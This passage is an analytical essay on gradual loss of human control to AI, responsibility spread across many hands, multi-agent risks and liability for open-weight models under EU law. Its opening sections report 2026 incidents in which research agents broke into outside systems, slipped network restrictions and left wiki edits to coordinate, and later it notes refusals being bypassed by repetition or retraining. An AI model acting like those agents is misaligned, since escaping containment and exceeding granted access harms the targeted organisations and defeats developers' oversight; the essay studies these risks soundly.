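The attack was one of many incidents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. Outside researchers found these traces on public pages. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about agent activity that might concern them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not mean that agents obtained private information or broke into anything.

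Finding these cases is expensive even for the company that holds the logs. OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of records month by month at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and it expects to notify more organisations, according to newmoney's *AI agents*, a Greek report on the review. One later discovery was that agents had obtained unpublished bushfire data from a New South Wales government website in June.

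California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. No court has tested these claims, and the higher figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their systems. Whatever the court decides, California had a company to sue in its own courts. It is seeking changes to OpenAI's practices as well as money, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

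All of this tracing started from something out of place, such as a stolen credential or a strange edit on a wiki. Suppose instead that, over ten years, a region's hospitals let hosted models take over their rotas, then their purchasing, and finally most decisions about who is treated first. Each hospital pays its bills, follows the usage rules and is satisfied with the results. Filters for forbidden requests have nothing to block, and no victim compares records with the developer. The logs would be complete, but nothing in them would look unusual. They would also be split among several competing developers, each of which could see its own customers' requests but not how many administrators the hospitals had stopped training. An investigator could find out whose model made a given decision, but that would not explain the harm, because no single decision would have caused it.

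### The pauses of 2026

It is easier to show that the developer can stop its own work. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights, although on 29 July staff found another version still running. OpenAI also stopped training the main model and others derived from it.

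Larger pauses followed. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused a late stage of training, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

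On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. OpenAI then said that it would suspend other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Reuters later reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

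These decisions were costly for companies in close competition, and they count against the idea that nobody can stop anything. No one has comparable control over antibiotic resistance. But the pauses mainly covered training, testing and internal use. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident did not affect the availability of its products, and it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold on its largest training run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept one new system from the public but left in place the systems businesses were already using, through which a gradual loss of control would happen.

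The developers also decided for themselves when to pause and resume work. After the attack, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI should have paused development of the models under its own risk policies. In February 2026, Anthropic had rewritten its main safety policy and weakened an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic paused some work in August anyway, so the pledge doesn't reliably predict what the company will do, and it could also choose not to pause another time. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's gives an outside authority the power to order a pause.

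### Pausing together

Anthropic's revised pledge reflects the difficulty of stopping alone. A developer that does so loses time and perhaps customers while its competitors carry on. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, mostly to the benefit of Anthropic and Google, so customers evidently switch. If one developer refused to let its model take over some kind of decision, many of its business customers could buy the service elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by limiting production and restricting trade.

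Many people inside the companies want something similar for AI development. In late July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The day the letter came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

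Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. First, developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies; second, they would coordinate with one another on the pace of progress; and third, governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. No company can take the other two steps alone. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The White House agreement at the end of the month provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but the companies can disregard it without legal penalty.

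Each developer now controls only its own work, but a binding agreement on pace would give the developers control as a group. It looks more feasible than a treaty among every doctor and farmer who uses antibiotics because it would involve only about ten companies, although the Chinese developers would have to join and several of them publish their model weights. However, the letter and the essay are mainly about how fast companies build new models. A slower pace would give hospitals, banks and ministries more time to consider what they delegate to their existing models, but it would not limit how much they delegate.

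## Why might a gradual loss of control have no single cause?

Each hospital or ministry decides only which parts of its own work to delegate to AI. If people lost control gradually, the harm would come from all these decisions combined, and perhaps no single contributor could have prevented it by choosing differently.

### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues attribute how well economies, cultures and governments serve people to two kinds of human control. People exercise explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control because these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep enough people healthy and willing to take part. In *Position* (2025), the conference version of their paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of control by supplying the work and thought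 instead.

Most people influence the economy by earning wages and spending them. Wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries, so companies compete to make things that workers want. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of labour and left people to do others, but AI could in time do nearly all cognitive work, including the new kinds that appear as old jobs go. As wages shrink, ordinary people's spending has less effect on what companies make, and a growing part of the economy could consist of automated companies trading with one another. Some of this could start before AI can do the jobs, because employers and students stop investing in skills they expect to lose value.

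*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this path as an unintentional risk and notes that people may welcome the first step, more capable AI, for its benefits.

Culture, meaning the stories, beliefs and habits that people pass on, has so far needed people to carry it, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. This check was never strict, as religious wars show, but it tied culture somewhat to human welfare. AI systems can now write and illustrate cheaply, and some people talk to chatbots as friends or partners. If AI systems produce, select and summarise much of a culture, ideas could spread without benefiting their human audience. Publishers who use AI save money, and readers immediately get something they like.

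Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and staff. Because citizens can strike, desert or work badly, rulers have had to keep enough of them content. A state that taxed AI companies, policed with autonomous machines and ran its offices on software would depend on its citizens much less. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Political scientists have long linked oil revenue to governments that answer less to the public, although Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes the endpoint of this path as an effective state without democratic participation. Elections could still continue, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that formal authority can outlast effective influence.

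A change in one domain makes changes in the others easier. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying, and people who are used to taking advice from AI are less likely to object when a ministry does the same. People often use one system to correct another, for example by voting for a government that will restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden without removing it. If a government taxes AI companies to support displaced workers, those workers come to depend on its goodwill while the government depends less on them.

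People may keep their jobs for much of this time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems working alone. If the assistants shift these teams' work away from human values, and the teams win anyway because they are more efficient, important work could drift from what people want while employment figures look normal. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a potential for severe distortion of a user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand. That is reassuring about individual conversations, but it is weak evidence either way about whole markets.

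### Why each handover can make sense

A medium-sized insurer might let an AI system settle small claims. Customers would get their money within minutes, the system would make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, and premiums would fall. Directors who refused it would be neglecting their duties, and they might lose customers to an insurer that accepted. But one more company would have stopped employing people who understand claims and might object to an unfair instruction from above. That harm would fall mostly on other people and be too small for the insurer to measure.

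For the first year or two, the insurer could easily go back. After ten years, the experienced staff have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the whole industry sets its prices on the assumption that software does the work. The change is now hard to reverse, though the directors never voted to make it permanent.

The insurer would keep its staff if the system paid unfair claims or lost files, but a system that follows its instructions well gives the insurer no reason to keep them.

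### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a version of this difficulty that philosophers and political theorists later applied to AI. He called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson was dissatisfied with blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, and with blaming the whole organisation, which ignores the differences between its members. He preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether that person's acts or omissions helped cause the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He did not think officials could escape responsibility simply by saying that someone else would have done the same.

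Thompson's method would give each insurer's board a small share of the responsibility, which many boards could reduce by pleading ignorance of the total. That may be a fair moral judgement, but it would not slow the trend. Thompson's officials also worked within one government, which had files, superiors and a minister who could change the policy, whereas nobody in a market has that power.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main case was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Programmers had made errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and operators had grown used to ignoring unexplained error messages. Nissenbaum listed three further barriers to accountability: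 people accept software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Such disclaimers are still common, so a company can own a product without being answerable for its effects.

The Therac-25 accidents left injured patients and a machine that engineers could take apart. But no defect in a single insurer's claims system would explain a gradual loss of control.

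Andreas Matthias, another philosopher, described a different difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning from its surroundings, it may behave in ways that its maker never intended and its operator could not foresee, and Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unfair. One objection is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice. This seems right for the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI decided to run the tests, even though nobody there planned the agents' moves.

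Gradual loss of control resembles Thompson's problem of many hands more closely than Matthias's responsibility gap. Matthias's gap arises because a machine behaves unpredictably, which can happen with only one machine and one owner. In a gradual loss of control, every claims system could work as its buyer expected. Thompson's problem can still arise in that case, because it comes from the number of people involved.

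Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe extended the argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, which both direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a system that failed or a person who abused it. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for cases in which a technology changes the conditions under which everybody makes choices. To understand an avalanche, they suggested, it is more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off, because on a steep enough slope another skier would have started the avalanche if the first had not.

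The question then becomes who could change the conditions, rather than who made a bad decision. For the insurers, those conditions include the price of AI services, the law on who may decide a claim, and what rivals are doing. The developer sets the price, within limits, and a legislature sets the law, but nobody controls what the rivals do.

### Systems that react to one another

The insurers' systems affect one another only through prices and competition. AI agents can also deal with one another directly, and then a failure may come from the exchange itself even though each agent is working properly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents that don't, and collusion where people want competition. In one experiment it cites, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues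 (2020), simple pricing algorithms competing in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude.

Hammond and colleagues conclude that making each agent faithful to its own user is not enough, because even well-behaved agents with similar goals can produce disastrous results together. They add that it may be unclear whether anyone is liable for an agent's action that neither its developer nor its user could reasonably have expected. Even when each agent has a responsible owner, it may be unclear how to divide liability for a joint harm. They regard many of these risks as collective action problems, which private companies will tend to neglect.

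Automated trading shows how hard it is to assign causes after the fact. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators traced the start to one large automated sale. Prosecutors later charged a London trader who had placed orders he meant to cancel, and researchers still disagree about how much the sale and his orders each contributed. The more useful response was to extend circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price moves too far too fast. They work no matter who started the fall, so somebody can control it without first settling who was to blame.

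A circuit breaker needs a body with authority over the whole market, and AI agents increasingly work where there is none. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. An organisation can govern every agent it runs internally. Organisations that share a platform need agreed rules, and the open internet has no central authority. With each step, failures move further beyond the reach of one organisation's controls, and some risks "fall to no existing actor".

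Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent have an identifiable party who answers for it. That would have saved OpenAI and Hugging Face several days of investigation. But even if all 200 insurers in a country complied and each answered fully for its own system, nobody would be answerable for how few people in the industry could decide a claim.

### An invented market of 200 firms

A market with few developers may still have nobody in control of it. The example below, in which all the numbers are invented, separates the number of developers from how easily their customers can change supplier.

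In a hypothetical industry of 200 firms, 170 (85 per cent) have automated the same kind of decision. Developers A, B, C and D supply the software to 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of these 170 firms. The harm begins if at least 110 firms (55 per cent of the industry) still rely on the software when the last experienced staff retire, because too few people are then left to train others. Until then, any firm can return to human decisions.

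If any one of the 170 firms gives up automation, 169 remain, which is 84.5 per cent, and the harm still happens. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without a given party's conduct, and by that test none of the firms caused it. It would take 61 firms giving up automation together to bring the number below 110.

The result is different for at least one developer. The table assumes that when a developer withdraws its service, its customers go back to having humans make decisions.

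| Developer that withdraws | Customers | Firms still automated | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 102 | 51% |
| B | 51 | 119 | 59.5% |
| C | 34 | 136 | 68% |
| D | 17 | 153 | 76.5% |

Only A can prevent the harm on its own. But if 8 of its 68 customers (about 12 per cent) switch to B, C or D, the number of automated firms returns to 110 and the harm still happens. Switching on that scale seems likely, because in the real market, Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of business use nearly halved in two years even though OpenAI withdrew nothing.

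A has done the same thing in both versions. If its customers stay, only A could have prevented the harm by itself, so it is natural to hold it responsible. If eight of them move, A can say, as every other firm can, that the harm would have happened anyway. On this test, A's responsibility depends on whether eight customers move and whether its rivals are willing to serve them.

The general rule is short. The 170 automated firms exceed the threshold by 60, so a developer with *d* customers, of whom a fraction *s* would switch, can prevent the harm only if

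*d* × (1 − *s*) > 60.

Concentration raises *d* and makes a developer more likely to be decisive, but substitution raises *s* and can cancel that effect. The number of developers matters less than either. If the same four companies had equal shares, each would have 42 or 43 customers and none could prevent the harm alone, even if no customer switched. A single supplier of all 170 firms could prevent it because its customers would have no other supplier.

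Timing also affects who can prevent the harm. When only 112 firms had automated, three of them could have brought the number below the threshold by going back, and so could the smallest developer, with its 11 or so customers. If all 200 firms automate and the shares stay the same, A's withdrawal is no longer enough, because it leaves 120 firms, or 60 per cent. Many parties can therefore prevent the harm early on, when the danger is easiest to overlook, but they lose that power as the danger becomes obvious.

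In practice, nobody would know where the threshold was. A firm that had dismissed its staff might also have to find another supplier, which makes switching more likely than in the table.

The test by which nobody is responsible may also be the wrong moral test. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. On this view, the 170 firms and four developers all share responsibility. That seems better than holding none of them responsible, but on its own it leaves 174 responsible parties, none of which can stop the harm by itself once customers can switch.

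Having few developers still makes joint action much easier, even when no single developer is decisive. Four developers can meet in one room, and if all four agreed to limit the service, customers could not switch to a rival among them. Even A and B together could keep the number below 110, provided that fewer than 59 of their 119 customers moved to C and D. This advantage depends on customers having no supplier outside the agreement, such as a published model that firms could run themselves.

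### What a developer could still fix

Some people would object that the example treats 170 firms as independent when they rely on four products. Computer scientists call many organisations' reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture. If one bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, they can normally try another, but that won't help if the other banks use the same model and it repeats the mistake. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification appears identically in every copy, which has no equivalent in a workforce of independent people.

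Where a shared flaw causes the harm, the developer has real control, because it introduced the flaw and can correct it for every customer of a hosted model at once. In the invented market, a correction by A would reach 68 firms, which may be unaware of the flaw or unable to fix it. The four developers may also share some flaws if they trained their models on similar material. So the problem of many hands is smaller for errors and biases than one would expect from the number of users.

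But the harm in the example came from the number of firms that had stopped using human judgement, so 110 perfect systems would have the same effect as 110 mediocre ones. Correcting the model's flaws might even lead some of the 30 firms that had held back to adopt it.

A different reply leaves the question of cause aside. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Developers look like good candidates because a single change to a developer's service would reach every customer, whereas an agreement among 61 firms would take a lot of negotiation and each firm would be tempted to leave it. For example, a developer could have humans decide a certain proportion of cases, which would keep them in practice, or it could warn customers when an industry was close to losing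 its expertise.

The developer's advantage depends on the safeguard, though. Unlike the developer, an insurer knows which staff it needs to keep and what happens when a customer appeals. An insurance regulator could require every insurer to keep enough trained people to work without AI for a month, whichever model it used, so insurers could not avoid the rule by changing supplier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also places much of the management of gradual loss of control downstream of the models, in how societies integrate AI and meet people's needs. But there are many regulators and industries, and no regulator sees the total either, while a developer's default settings apply across all those industries at once. The cheapest arrangement for this harm would probably combine duties on developers with duties on their customers.

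### Doubts about the scenario

All this assumes that people would delegate too much, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but argue that it gains power only if people grant it. They expect many jobs to change into specifying what AI systems should do and checking the results, much as factory work changed from manual labour to supervising machines. They think poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that the risks of giving AI whole tasks will naturally discourage "ceding too much control".

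Narayanan and Kapoor also think that competition does less damage than people fear. American steamboat and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the costs. Waymo, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as the most cautious developer of self-driving cars, did best, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Such races happen within particular industries, so the two want industry regulators to deal with them.

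This argument is strong for failures that people can see, such as a car crash, which has a time, a place and a manufacturer. But Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample. There, it is extremely hard to attribute harm to a company's product, market forces were arguably not enough, and regulators acted slowly. The insurers' case looks more like social media than like cars. The check Narayanan and Kapoor describe also depends on mistakes, so it would weaken as AI systems became more reliable. They concede that a person who has to approve every decision either starts approving without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor, which Kulveit and colleagues could use as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on audits, monitoring, limited permissions and actions that people can reverse, all of which would help if organisations kept enough skilled people to use them.

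Their second argument is about speed. In a September 2025 follow-up essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reported that about 12 per cent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. They credit malpractice law and professional codes with keeping doctors careful. These figures are now old. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues described organisations as rapidly deploying agents for tasks such as processing documents, answering customers and writing software, but said that agents struggle most in fields such as law, where checking the result takes an expert.

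Slow adoption is a weaker objection to this scenario than to a sudden takeover, because *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that could take decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make it an ordinary technology. Slow adoption does give institutions more time to react, which helps a lot if they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

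Others doubt the step from dependence to disempowerment, since people depend on power grids and surgeons without being ruled by them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also leaves open how influence is distributed among people. If AI did most of the work but still obeyed a few thousand shareholders and officials, control would remain with humans, although most people would have none. That would be a serious injustice, but identifiable people would be responsible for it, so it would not be an ownerless threat. For it to become a loss of control to AI, those few would also have to lose the ability to overrule their systems. Competition among them might cause that, but that needs a separate argument.

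Narayanan and Kapoor say their concern about accumulated harm roughly matches the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes, except that her account relies largely on attackers and theirs on "the current path of capitalism". They expect mass job losses in some occupations, growing inequality and weaker democracies, and consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. If they are right, people could still reverse much of the damage, but the problem of many hands would remain, because each of these harms would also build up from decisions that seemed reasonable to the people who made them.

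## Who answers for a model whose weights are public?

In the invented market, the four developers could prevent the harm by withdrawing together, but an open-weight model could remove that power. If 110 of the 170 automated firms (about 65 per cent) switched to it and ran it themselves, the harm would still happen, and the model's maker could not turn it off.

### What the developer gives up

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. It can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

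Supporters of open models accept much of this. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in favour of open weights (Slater 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). The signatories concede in the letter that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" (Microsoft 2026).

Developers build some safeguards into the model itself by training it to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, notes that users can get round these refusals with further training or cleverly worded requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers only had to repeat the request a few times before it complied.

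When a model's weights are public, its developer loses information about how people use it. For a gradual loss of control, this matters more than people's ability to remove the model's refusals, which would interest an attacker but not an insurer delegating its claims work. Anthropic had its users' conversations, so it could report that users were delegating complete tasks more often. No one party has the conversations from thousands of private copies, and download counts do not show what people do with the files.

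Users gain some of the control that the developer loses. AISI points out that an open-weight model gives them a dependable base that the provider cannot change or discontinue. A hospital might want that very much, but it also means nobody could later take the model out of use.

### How far open models lag behind

The lag between closed and open models matters because it limits how long closed developers could hold back a capability by agreement. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Both figures concern overall ability. The May estimate uses an index that combines many tests, on which the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6,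 released in April, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November).

Newer estimates for particular skills show a longer lag. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and in October it found six to seven months on cybersecurity. AISI's July estimate for cybersecurity was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined one of the same models, GLM-5.2, and judged it significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible because a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability when the best models improve quickly.

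For a gradual loss of control, the exact lag between open and closed models matters less than it seems to. Once open models can settle small insurance claims, an insurer has little reason to care how far ahead the best closed model is, and may care more about price. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far in the attack.

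### Who publishes, and where

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Until about 2025, the open models people discussed were almost always Meta's Llama series, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026).

American companies still publish models, but usually not their best. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a hosted model, and Epoch AI scores the open model 9 points lower. Google publishes its Gemma models and keeps Gemini on its own computers. Some Chinese companies also withhold the weights of certain models, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

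On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. A week later, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, and that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist. The Chinese government could probably stop its companies from publishing new models, but it could not recall a model whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3.

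### One model, four parties

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the company is fairly clearly answerable in its own country, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is too.

European Union law answers more of this question, so suppose the patients are in Portugal. A laboratory in China publishes a model on a hub, a website that stores models for download. A company in Lisbon trains the model further on medical notes to sort patients by urgency, and sells the result. A clinic in Porto runs the product on its own server.

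The EU's AI Act covers the laboratory in China. It puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free and from outside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that uploading a model to a public hub can count as placing it on the market, and that the uploader is the provider.

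The EU's AI Act requires less of a laboratory that publishes a model's weights than of a company selling a closed model. If anyone may freely use, change and redistribute the model, and the laboratory does not charge for it, the laboratory need not write technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The European Commission says that a licence banning commercial use would not qualify for these exemptions.

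The exemptions end if the model poses "systemic risk". The Commission presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it can also designate models below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took less, which puts all three below the threshold. GPT-4, from 2023, is above it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, although Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Developers have learned to do more with less computation, and some train a new model partly on the output of a stronger one. The guidelines don't require them to count the computation used to train the stronger model. The newest open models may well have crossed the threshold, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

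A laboratory whose model does pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk for as long as the model is in use, which is hard to do when it cannot see that use. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could remove the files from the hub, but the copy in Porto would keep running unless the clinic deleted it.

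**The company in Lisbon.** Anyone who alters a model can become the provider of the altered version. The Commission's indicative test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each word fragment. If the Lisbon company trained a model with 30 billion parameters in use on a billion fragments of medical notes, it would need about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the threshold. If it could not find or estimate the original figure, a lower threshold would apply, but its training would still use less than a hundredth of that amount.

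The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This protects small firms from paperwork meant for large ones. But removing a model's refusals takes so little computation that somebody could do it and stay far below the computation threshold for becoming a provider. The Commission has some room to treat that person as a provider anyway, because the threshold is only a proxy for whether the change significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

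The Lisbon company still has duties because it sells a finished AI system, which the Act regulates separately. It is also the most likely target of a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

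The laboratory might rely on that exclusion, since it gave the weights away. Its case would be weaker if it released the free model to attract customers to its paid services, a strategy that *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) attributes to China. The AI Act's definitions cover supply in the course of a commercial activity even when it is free, so the same upload could give the laboratory duties under the Act and still leave it outside the directive. The directive also covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. This excludes models published earlier, but not a product that the Lisbon company later builds on one of them.

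The hub stores the files, but in the Commission's example the uploader, not the host, is the provider. The directive makes some online platforms liable if they fail to identify a supplier within a month, though this would probably seldom apply to a site that gives away files under the laboratory's name.

The clinic decides what the system does. Suppose a doctor notices after a year that it underrates chest pain in women. The laboratory can only publish a better model, and the hub can post a warning. The Lisbon company can send the clinic a correction if the two have a maintenance contract. The clinic can stop using the system that afternoon. The chain works fairly well for a fault like this, because the two parties nearest the patient have both control and a good chance of being liable. The worst case is a shorter chain, in which the clinic downloads a version that a hobbyist altered and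 gave away, because the patient may then have nobody to sue except the clinic.

The chain works much less well if the system makes no noticeable mistakes but, after ten years, few nurses in the country can judge urgency without it. No patient has a claim, and nobody has the records that the developer of a hosted model would hold. The Lisbon company may know its own customers, but nobody knows how many clinics have set up the model themselves.

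### Should release carry a duty?

Releasing a model's weights is a single decision, made by a known developer on a known date. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It could have cancelled the release during those 11 days, but it could not undo it afterwards. Deployers' later decisions are scattered and hard to see, so the law has good reason to attach a duty to the release decision. The Montreal Protocol similarly limited the production of CFCs rather than regulating refrigerator owners.

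*Beyond the Binary* found no generally accepted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, and it proposes tiers that let developers open a model further as they demonstrate more safety. An August 2026 opinion article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risk of certain frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

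Making the developer liable for everything anyone later does with the model would be far more severe than a duty to test before release, which is fairly modest. The developer earns nothing directly from the clinic in Porto, cannot see what it does, and could not set a sensible price for the risk. Most developers would probably stop publishing capable models, and those that carried on would tend to be beyond the reach of the courts. A judgment is much easier to collect from Google or Mistral than from a laboratory in China, so the rule could end open release where it is easiest to regulate and leave the strongest open models untouched.

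Restricting open models would mean losing considerable benefits. AISI itself needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists cost, control over data and less dependence on a few proprietary or foreign providers among the reasons organisations adopt open models, and notes that Canada's national AI strategy supports them partly to reduce that dependence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes open models as a possible basis for a "third stack", technology that would let middle-sized countries avoid relying on either the United States or China. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restricting open models currently poses a greater risk to innovation and liberty than the models pose to security.

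Defence is another benefit, though people dispute its size. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its own defence, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replied that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

The independence argument deserves particular weight here because concentrated influence is part of the worry about gradual loss of control. A clinic with its own copy of a model does not have to accept a developer's new prices or rules. But it can still become dependent on AI, and it can lose its experienced nurses just as easily as a clinic that rents its model.

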